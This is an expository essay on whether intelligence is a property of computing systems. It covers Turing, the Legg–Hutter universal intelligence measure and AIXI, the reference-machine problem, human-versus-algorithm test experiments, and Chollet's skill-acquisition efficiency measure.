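# Intelligence as a Property of Computing Systems and the Range of Possible Intelligence

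## What it means to call intelligence a property of computation

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hold that intelligence is a natural property, which any suitably organised computing system can have to some degree. This claim has three parts. First, a system is intelligent because of what it computes, whether it is made of neurons, silicon or something else. Second, humans occupy a limited part of the range of possible intelligence, and other systems could be less or more intelligent. Third, AI therefore need not stop at or near the human level. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines depends on this third part. Someone can accept one part and reject another, for instance by agreeing that a computer could think but denying that anything could think much better than people do.

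A working definition of intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed from definitions by psychologists. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. When a dog learns a trick, the dog is the agent and the trainer with the treats is part of its environment.

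The claim is naturalistic. It treats intelligence as something that exists in the world and that ordinary science can study, and it defines intelligence without reference to people. Mass is also independent of people, since a stone had mass before anyone weighed it. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, instead gives a person's standing within a group of people. IQ was originally the age at which a child performed, divided by the child's true age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Legg and Hutter reject such a relative measure for machines, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and because the group would change with every advance in technology.

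### Turing and the question of material

The argument that material does not matter goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing admitted only digital computers to the game but argued that this restriction was not severe. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a digital computer planned in the nineteenth century, would have run on wheels and cards. Since that machine was not electrical and all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, Turing concluded that the use of electricity in both modern computers and nervous systems cannot matter to the theory. He thought that anyone looking for a real likeness should look for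 one in mathematical function.

The imitation game is less naturalistic than the argument around it, because a machine does well in it by resembling people. Turing recognised that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does, just as a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this objection "very strong" and replied only that it would not apply to a machine that did play the game well. A machine's failure at the game would therefore prove little, though success would count in its favour.

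### Turing machines and what they can compute

The equivalence of computers rests on work Turing published in 1936. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer. It has a processor, which is always in one of a finite number of states, and an unlimited tape of squares that hold one symbol each. At every step the machine reads one square, and a fixed table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state comes next. For example, a machine needs only two rules to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. If the square holds a stroke, the machine moves right, and if the square is blank, it writes a stroke and stops.

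Any device with finitely many states has a table of this kind. Turing's example in 1950 was a wheel that turns by a third every second unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. The three positions and the lever's two settings make six cases. A table that lists the wheel's next position in each case, and the position in which the lamp is lit, describes the device completely. A computer with this table in its memory can work out what the wheel will do, and so can imitate it. Computational universality generalizes this ability. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.

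A very simple machine can be a universal computer. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) mentions a universal Turing machine with four states and six symbols that uses only 22 instructions. Such a machine could run any program that a supercomputer can, but it does nothing interesting without a program. Universality alone therefore does not make a machine intelligent, so the claim that intelligence is computation has to be about particular programs or processes.

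The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached separately in 1936, is commonly stated as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Church-Turing Thesis*). An effective procedure is one that a person could follow by rule, with pencil and paper and no flashes of insight, such as long division. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective" is an informal notion, but nearly everyone in the field accepts it. According to the encyclopedia, recent writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand it. The thesis concerns rule-following procedures and does not imply that a brain works by following them.

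An argument about brains needs a stronger, physical version of the Church-Turing thesis. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. Deutsch regarded this as an empirical principle, with the same standing as the conservation of energy. People can build calculators only because the laws of physics permit devices that add. Different laws might have permitted a device that decides, within a set time, whether any given program will ever stop, which no Turing machine can do for all programs. A theory that predicted such a device would be testable, because an ordinary computer could run the programs one after another, and the theory would fail if one of them stopped after the device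 had marked it as endless.

The perfect form of the principle is too strong for Turing machines in classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine has only countably many possible inputs. Deutsch therefore proposed a universal quantum computer, which computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine but can do certain tasks faster. Quanta Magazine (2015) described a more modest form, in which the simulation must be efficient but need only be as accurate as anyone wishes. It reported that nobody had yet deduced even this form from the laws of physics, partly because there was no theory joining quantum mechanics to gravity. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, separates the mathematical thesis from the physical one and defends only a modest version of the physical thesis.

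Legg and Hutter make an even weaker assumption, that a computer could in principle calculate the probabilities of future events to any accuracy. They know of no law in standard physics that rules this out, and if physicists found one, a computable approximation would still work in a huge range of situations. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it supports the argument that if the brain is an ordinary physical system, then some program matches its behaviour to any desired accuracy. That program might be far too slow to be practical, and critics deny that matching the brain's behaviour would amount to intelligence.

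*Intelligence as Computation* (Brock, 2024), a roboticist's attempt to unify the field, counts digital, analog, quantum and mechanical processes as computation. According to Brock, all of them can in principle solve the same problems, although some problems are far easier in one medium than in another. Brock also sees no good reason to attribute intelligence to the brain but not the body, since the retina processes an image before the rest of the brain receives it.

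Brock adds that only some computations are intelligent, distinguished by a group of principles that researchers have not yet identified. Some restriction is needed, because otherwise Turing's clicking wheel would count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter instead define intelligence by how well a system performs, whatever its inner workings. "What a system computes" can therefore mean either the answers it gives or the way it reaches them, and people who agree that intelligence is computation may still disagree about which they mean.

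### Simplicity as a quantity

Universal machines also make it possible to measure how simple an object is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it with a loop. A string of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. Fewer than one string in 500 of that length has a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string.

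The choice of universal machine makes little difference to a string's Kolmogorov complexity, because a program for one machine can run on another with a translating program added in front, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the string. A more serious limitation is that no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so in practice researchers have to approximate it.

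This bears on intelligence because much reasoning is a search for the simplest pattern that fits. Legg and Hutter give the example of a test question that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and 58 for k = 5. Both answers fit the data. Testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler, and Kolmogorov complexity gives "simpler" an exact meaning that does not depend on human taste.

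### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which gave later writers their phrase for the variety of minds that could exist. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in this space the animals on Earth, extraterrestrial life, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, stresses how alike the evolved part of the space is in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Animals, plants and bacteria all use essentially the same molecular machine, ATP synthase, which has hardly changed in two billion years, but engineers building an AI need not keep any such inherited feature.

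In Yampolskiy's summary, Sloman held that the space of possible minds contains many discontinuities, so it is neither a continuum nor a simple division between things with minds and things without. Sloman gives an example in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010). A simple control loop compares a signal with an expectation, acts on the difference and keeps no record. A system that stores descriptions of its own states and compares them over time has a component that the loop lacks, and improving the loop will not gradually produce one. In another text, Sloman recommends judging each design against the demands of its niche, and expects this to reveal trade-offs on several dimensions. This fits poorly with the idea that every system has intelligence "to some degree", which suggests that all designs lie along one line.

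Yampolskiy defends a bolder thesis, that human minds are a tiny part of an infinite space of possible minds, but neither of the two arguments for it gives any reason to expect minds more intelligent than humans. The first treats a mind as software. A mind whose favourite number is N can be copied with the number changed to N + 1, and this can be repeated forever, whereas only about 100 billion humans have ever lived. This shows that there are infinitely many possible minds, but a copy with a new favourite number is no more intelligent than the original, so the argument does not bear on how many levels of intelligence there are. The second argument inserts longer and longer delays after each step of a mind's computation. The resulting minds differ in speed, but all are slower than the original.

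People who dislike the computational claim can also use the idea of a space of minds. AISB (2026), a British society for AI research, advertised a talk on the subject by warning that a narrow view of minds risks devaluing human cognition as a "machine-like, algorithmic process".

### Ranking and measuring

Describing intelligence in levels assumes a scale, and scales differ in the comparisons they allow. A ranking, such as the finishing order of a race, shows who beat whom but not by how much. Any numbers in the right order can represent a ranking, so 1, 2, 3 could be replaced by 1, 50, 51, and the gaps between the numbers mean nothing. On a temperature scale the gaps do have meaning, because a difference of ten degrees is the same anywhere on the scale. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because that comparison requires a true zero as well as equal steps, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures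 are 68 and 50.

Turing's 1950 paper defines a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in. His example of a clicking wheel has three states and a capacity of about 1.6, while the Manchester computer of the day had a capacity of about 165,000. Two wheels together have nine joint states and a capacity of about 3.2, exactly double that of one wheel. Because capacities add when machines are combined, "twice the storage" has a plain meaning. Intelligence has no accepted measure that adds in this way, and Yampolskiy lists as an open question whether two minds can be added together at all.

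IQ does not provide an absolute scale, because the spread of its scores depends on convention. According to Legg and Hutter, testers commonly set the standard deviation at 15 points in the United States and 25 in Europe. Someone one standard deviation above average therefore scores 115 or 125, and is 15 or 25 per cent "more intelligent" than the average person, depending on the convention. Different abilities may also need different scales. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Ivan Havel's proposal for a space with one axis per ability, in which some axes allow true measurements, some allow only a ranking from "weaker" to "stronger", and some allow only a yes or no.

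The parts of the original claim need different kinds of scale. A ranking is enough to support the statement that some machine is more intelligent than every human. The statement that humans fill only a small part of the range is about distances, so it needs a scale with equal steps. A ranking alone doesn't determine how large the human portion is.

### Performance, learning and consciousness

A young child does most things worse than an adult but learns some of them faster. Whether the child is less intelligent depends on whether intelligence means current performance or the ability to learn new skills. Most IQ tests measure performance, so a quick learner with little schooling can score badly on them. Legg and Hutter point out that solving a hard problem immediately may only reflect experience, and that solving it eventually may require little intelligence, since blindly trying a vast number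 of solutions can work. They instead judge intelligence by how quickly a system adapts, given the constraints of the problem.

Software can perform well at a task but be slow to learn it. DQN, a program from the company DeepMind that learns Atari video games from scratch, reached human level or better at many of the games. But when Shanahan, an AI researcher, ran DQN and watched it practise Space Invaders, its gunship moved around the bottom of the screen for hours and achieved nothing. DQN would rank much higher by final score than by speed of learning.

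Consciousness is a separate question from intelligence. Legg and Hutter count it toward intelligence only to the extent that it measurably affects performance. Shanahan doubts that human-level intelligence requires it, and thinks a machine might be aware of its surroundings without being able to feel emotion or suffer. Sloman considers the everyday notion too confused for science. For example, most people agree that a sleeper is unconscious, but also that a sleepwalker who opens a door must have seen the handle, which suggests some consciousness.

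### Five views

There are five main positions on the claim. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as one measurable quantity, an agent's average success over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Humans have no special place on that scale. Others define intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, so it could have a maximum, and people could be close to it. A third group denies that abilities have any single order, so a machine can surpass people at some tasks and trail them at others without being more or less intelligent overall. Some thinkers argue from universality that people can already understand anything that has an explanation, which would leave machines only advantages such as speed and memory. The remaining critics hold that intelligence is not computation, however well a computer may imitate it.

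## The view that intelligence is one quantity with no special human level

Legg and Hutter gave the most exact version of the view that intelligence is a single quantity. They wanted one measure for people, dogs, flies and machines, and they began with psychologists' existing definitions of human intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, described intelligence as a faculty of adapting to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn defined it as a capacity to learn from experience, and W. V. Bingham as the ability to solve new problems. Robert Sternberg defined it as skill at achieving whatever one wants in life, which might be good grades for one person and a basketball career for another.

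These definitions all describe an individual dealing with its environment. They imply that the individual can succeed or fail, so it must have some goal. Their emphasis on learning implies that the individual does not know the environment in advance, so doing well at one familiar task is not enough. Legg and Hutter combine these features in their working definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

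Other definitions list particular mental abilities. A statement signed by 52 experts, for example, mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities and do not specify which ones a system needs, because a machine might succeed with abilities that people lack. Their definition therefore has no special human level.

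Legg and Hutter also do not count efficient use of resources as part of intelligence, though they accept that efficient algorithms are an important aim for engineers. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

### The formula

To turn the definition into mathematics, Legg and Hutter needed a way to give an agent a goal without language, since a dog or a simple program would not understand an explanation. Animal trainers solve this problem with food. In the formula, the environment sends the agent a number, called a reward, with every observation, and the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player tosses two 50-cent coins, guesses beforehand how many heads will come up, and keeps both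 coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent, also called its Legg–Hutter score, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, defined formally as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The rule could describe a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The symbol μ stands for an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The sign Σ means the formula adds up results over all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Without this restriction, most environments would have no finite description and little structure for an agent to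 learn.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, and it always lies between 0 and 1. This limit addresses a problem with comparing agents over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the first has 900 and the second has 936. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards matter compared with late ones. Instead of choosing one weighting for all cases, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so each environment determines how its own rewards shrink over time.

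K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more. The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose to favor simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations.

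Following this principle can sometimes lead to disaster. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "yes" wins the note, so a sensible player soon says "yes" every time. But the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round, and a less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, given what the player knows. Their formula therefore averages an agent's success over many environments instead of judging it by any one.

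The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An extremely intricate environment could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It would be easy, but its weight would be small because its description is long.

A small example with three environments shows how the formula works. Agent A does best in the most complex environment and agent B does best in the simplest.

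| Complexity | Weight | A's success | A's contribution | B's success | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Total | | | 0.097 | | 0.233 |

B's score is more than twice A's, although A's average success over the three environments is higher (0.57 against 0.47). B scores higher because the simplest environment has sixteen times the weight of the most complex one.

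### Where different agents fall on the scale

Legg and Hutter checked whether the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores very low because it cannot exploit even the plainest pattern. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. It played chess superbly but could do nothing else, and chess is one environment with a small weight. A basic learning program scores higher than Deep Blue. The program keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

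The program improves if it remembers more. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its last one, and a program that does not record its last action cannot learn this. Planning also helps. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns sixteen times what resting would earn at that moment. A program that considers only the next reward rests at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that considers the next two rewards climbs. Legg and Hutter say that for more complicated agents, it is usually hard to prove which has the higher score.

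Legg and Hutter did not know where humans belong on the scale. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, which is no help in most computable environments. Legg and Hutter suggested that some machine learning algorithms might score higher than people, and said that only experiments could settle the matter. The formula therefore gives humans no special position, but it does not show that they rank low.

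### AIXI, the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines a method of prediction with a method of planning.

AIXI predicts using a version of Solomonoff induction, named after the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation. Suppose the shortest program for a fair coin is 3 bits long and the shortest program for a coin that always lands heads is 5 bits long. The starting weights, 1/8 and 1/32, favour the fair coin by four to one. Three heads in a row have a probability of 1/8 with the fair coin and 1 with the other, so the weights become 1/64 and 1/32, which favour the coin that always lands heads by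 two to one.

AIXI plans by considering every response the environment might give to each action it could take, then every action it could take next, and so on. Its current weights determine how likely each response is. It works backwards from the end of each sequence, averaging over the environment's responses and picking the best of its own actions at each point. It then takes the first action of the best plan.

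No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Even if one could, the planning would take far too much computation. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked whether a computer could approach AIXI's choices. For some uncomputable quantities, a program can produce an answer and keep improving it until it is as close as anyone wants, although nobody can tell when it is that close. Leike and Hutter think that any ideal of a perfect agent must be approachable in this way to be useful as a guide to practical research.

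Leike and Hutter proved that the standard form of AIXI fails this test. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and a program that estimates the two values ever more closely may never establish that they are equal. The other is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future assumes that the interaction will continue forever. They removed both problems by changing the definition of value and accepting an agent whose choices are within any chosen margin of the best. A computer can approach this nearly optimal agent, though not at any practical speed.

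Computable agents can also, in principle, come close to the top of the scale. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a computable agent can score as close to AIXI as anyone wishes, so the scale has no gap between AIXI and all computable agents. The agent needs only a table of AIXI's actions for enough early rounds that later rewards hardly affect the total. The proof does not show that anyone could build such an agent, since the table would have to cover every possible history of those rounds.

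### AGI and superintelligence on the same scale

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, applies the Legg–Hutter score to current questions about AI. Legg and Hutter are among its authors, so it develops their 2007 view but does not independently support it. The report treats intelligence as a continuum and places three kinds of system on it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system roughly as intelligent as a single person, which the report defines as the median human level on most cognitive tasks. AI systems already surpass people in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) surpasses people in virtually all human activities. AlphaGo, which plays only the game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are therefore not ASI. Universal AI, which includes AIXI,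 is the upper end of the continuum.

Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with large groups of experts, not with a single person. An ASI must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology and knowledge that existed in 2010. Without this limit, the standard would rise whenever people acquired better tools, and the experts could in theory build an ASI and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining an ASI as a system whose performance would be virtually unchanged by adding a large group of people. They rejected this definition partly because people would still have to use the system to get results they found worthwhile.

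The report does not calculate a score for any of these systems and says that its use of the measure is not literal. It argues that exact thresholds are unnecessary as long as ASI is clearly far above AGI. Its thresholds refer to people, so the human level appears in the names for parts of the scale but not in the scale itself. "AGI" marks where people happen to be, and the formula gives no reason to expect progress either to stop there or to continue past it. Genewein and colleagues base their claim that AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level on practical advantages of digital systems, such as speed and exact copying.

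A single score can also hide differences among a system's abilities. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to be far above the human level in some abilities and below it in others, even if the ideal measure rises smoothly as computing power grows. They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI is a method of learning, so a fair comparison would first give it all of the model's training data. Even then, a specialised system could score higher on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually outperform it as the tests became broader.

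Genewein and colleagues see a partial link between AIXI and current practice. Training a large model to predict internet text can be regarded as a limited approximation of universal prediction, and AIXI's design suggests adding explicit planning to such a predictor. They call these arguments incomplete. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains, and theory about AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI.

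### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In the example above, the three environments had complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. On another universal machine they might have 6, 4 and 2 bits. Agent A would then score about 0.284 and agent B about 0.069, so A would be the more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

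Changing the reference machine makes little difference to the complexity of a long string, but the weights in the formula depend exponentially on complexity, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. They proposed using only simple machines and expected that the choice among these would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents.

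In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be if there is no such limit. A system that only makes predictions recovers from bad starting weights after a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees what happens next whatever it predicted. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If its starting weights make a harmless action look terrible, it may never try that action and so never find out that it was harmless.

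Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter choose any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that acts normally while the agent behaves that way but never rewards it again if it does anything else. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. AIXI will follow the chosen behaviour as long as it expects even a small reward for doing so. Because it never departs from that behaviour, it never gets evidence that departing from it would not end its rewards. In a task of predicting bits, AIXI could be stuck with a method that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

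The choice of reference machine can change the score drastically. A version of AIXI that uses one reference machine can score almost as low as possible when another machine determines the weights. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. If human behaviour is computable, people also score almost as high as AIXI on some reference machine, so the formula alone cannot show that humans are far from the top.

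Removing the weights would not help, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads to that situation and then gives one of them the maximum reward forever and the other nothing. The ranking of agents therefore comes entirely from the weights, which depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it might still serve as a gold standard for AI.

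Defenders of the score can reply that these reference machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller imagined universal machines imitating one another, with imitation more likely when the translating program was shorter, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Another idea is to require short translating programs to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. This requirement may not exclude every dogmatic machine either. Leike and Hutter estimate that translating in one direction can take as few as ten bits. The length in the other direction depends partly on how complicated the chosen behaviour is, and doing nothing is a simple behaviour.

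Another reply is to make the agent explore more. AIXI explores only when it expects, given its weights, that the knowledge will be useful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends additions such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current weights, and acts for a time as if it were true. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an exploring agent that a computer can approach in the limit and whose average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks to zero. Leike and Hutter are less satisfied with such agents because the agents have to try actions that are probably very harmful or dangerous. Extra exploration also improves only the agent. The score still needs a reference machine, so the problem of ranking remains.

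I think the objection defeats the idea that the formula gives one objective number, but not the broader view. Legg and Hutter's simple agents ranked in roughly the same order under the natural choices of machine they considered. An agent that scores well under many different machines is more capable in a sense that does not depend on any one of them.

### Whether all computable environments matter

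People and machines act in one world, so an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of useful intelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept this criticism as reasonable and suggest limiting the measure to tasks of current or future human interest. That limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A milder option would keep every task but give more weight to those that interest people, for instance by choosing a reference machine on which those tasks have short programs. Either change would make the score more relevant, but it would also bring human interests into a scale that was supposed to be independent of them. It could also move people up the scale, since they are likely to be good at many of the tasks they care about.

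Another criticism is that the formula gives too much weight to trivial environments. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) points out that if testers drew environments at random according to the weights, an environment with a complexity of one bit would come up half the time, and one of 20 bits about once in a million draws. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well on all of them. Many simple environments also fail to distinguish between agents, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

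Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although no set of tests can check for every regularity. If the definition referred only to a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They argue that researchers should likewise keep the ideal definition of intelligence and look for better tests. This answers the complaint that the score is impractical, but not that its weights are wrong.

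AIXI is also limited as a model of a real-world agent because it cannot regard itself or another AIXI as part of the world. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI is itself uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory lets an agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

### Giving people and an algorithm the same test

Researchers at universities in Spain and Australia tried to build a practical test from these ideas in a project called ANYNT. An earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo had used letter series of known complexity, such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. People's results correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But other researchers then showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on typical IQ questions, so such series could not measure both machines and people.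 The ANYNT team replaced them with interactive environments.

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) describes a test in which the subject moves between connected cells while two other agents, Good and Evil, move in fixed, repeating patterns. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones, but the subject does not know at first which is which. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that moves at random can expect an average of 0. The seven exercises had three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves each, for a total of 350 moves. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that no symbol, such as a skull and crossbones, would reveal which agent was Evil.

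The experiment compared 20 people with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The experimenters chose Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on random environments, which gave it an advantage. They generated 20 versions of the test and gave each version to one person and to Q-learning.

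Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and people earned 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The two did about equally well at every size of environment. Both tended to earn less as the patterns became more complex, and this relationship was stronger for Q-learning (a correlation of −0.44) than for people (−0.26). With only 20 people, the experiment cannot show that the two are equal, but it did not find the large human advantage that the researchers expected.

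Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They later suggested several reasons. The environments were simple enough for Q-learning to store information about nearly every situation. Good and Evil did not react to the subject, and the exercises were independent, so people could not apply what they learned in one exercise to the next.

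This conclusion depends on a judgement that the researchers made before the experiment. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis from the same project, describes a plan to check whether the difference in scores matched the real difference expected between people and the algorithm. That check treats it as known that people are more intelligent than the algorithm, and uses this to judge the test. Someone who fully accepted Legg and Hutter's view could instead take the result as evidence that people are not especially good at learning in arbitrary environments, as Legg and Hutter had suggested. The experiment is too limited to support this reading either, because the researchers heavily simplified the environments and estimated complexity only from how far a compression program could shorten the patterns.

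As a remedy, the team proposed giving more weight to environments that involve social interaction, reactive agents and knowledge that builds up over time. They recognised that a test that relies too much on knowledge may measure what a subject already knows instead of how well it learns. These environments also resemble the ones people live in, so if people beat simple algorithms on the revised test, part of their advantage may come from the choice of environments.

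## The view that intelligence is efficiency and may have a maximum

François Chollet's rival definition of intelligence responds to the same worry the ANYNT team had, that tests can reward prior knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence because engineers can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying more practice data. If a programmer writes an answer to every question that a chatbot might receive, the only intelligence involved is the programmer's. To illustrate the effect of more data, Chollet described a table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one and copies its response. With enough stored situations, the table could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

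Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for much else. A machine may play well using a method that works only for chess. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge.

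### Priors, experience and difficulty

For a single task, Chollet's measure is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet weights the result by how much people value skill at the task, gives less credit to systems that reach the required skill only some of the time, and averages over a chosen set of tasks. The last three quantities in the expression all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, because they are measured against the shortest program that does the task well enough.

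Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has before it starts. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts. Experience is the relevant information that the system encounters during practice and has not yet absorbed. A system that learns everything useful in ten rounds therefore has ten rounds of experience, while one that needs a hundred rounds has a hundred.

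Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution differs from the simplest program that fits the practice examples. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", so a simple rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. But the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets this point right. If the simplest rule had kept working, the task would have no generalisation difficulty, and success at it would add nothing to a system's score.

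Suppose two programs learn a game with a difficulty of 0.5 and both reach a skill of 0.8. The shortest adequate solution is 1,000 bits long, and each program starts with 200 of those bits, so its priors are 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2. Program A learns the rest from 800 bits of relevant information, so its experience is 0.8. Program B absorbs so little at a time that it needs the same facts repeated, and its experience adds up to 3,800 bits, or 3.8. A scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4, and B scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.1. The programs are equally skilled, but by Chollet's measure A is four times as intelligent.

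A real example is Five, a program that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. It beat top players after 45,000 years of simulated play, though only in a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) estimates that professionals spend less than ten years learning Dota, so Five had more than 4,500 times as much practice. Years of play only roughly measure experience in Chollet's sense, which excludes anything irrelevant or already learned.

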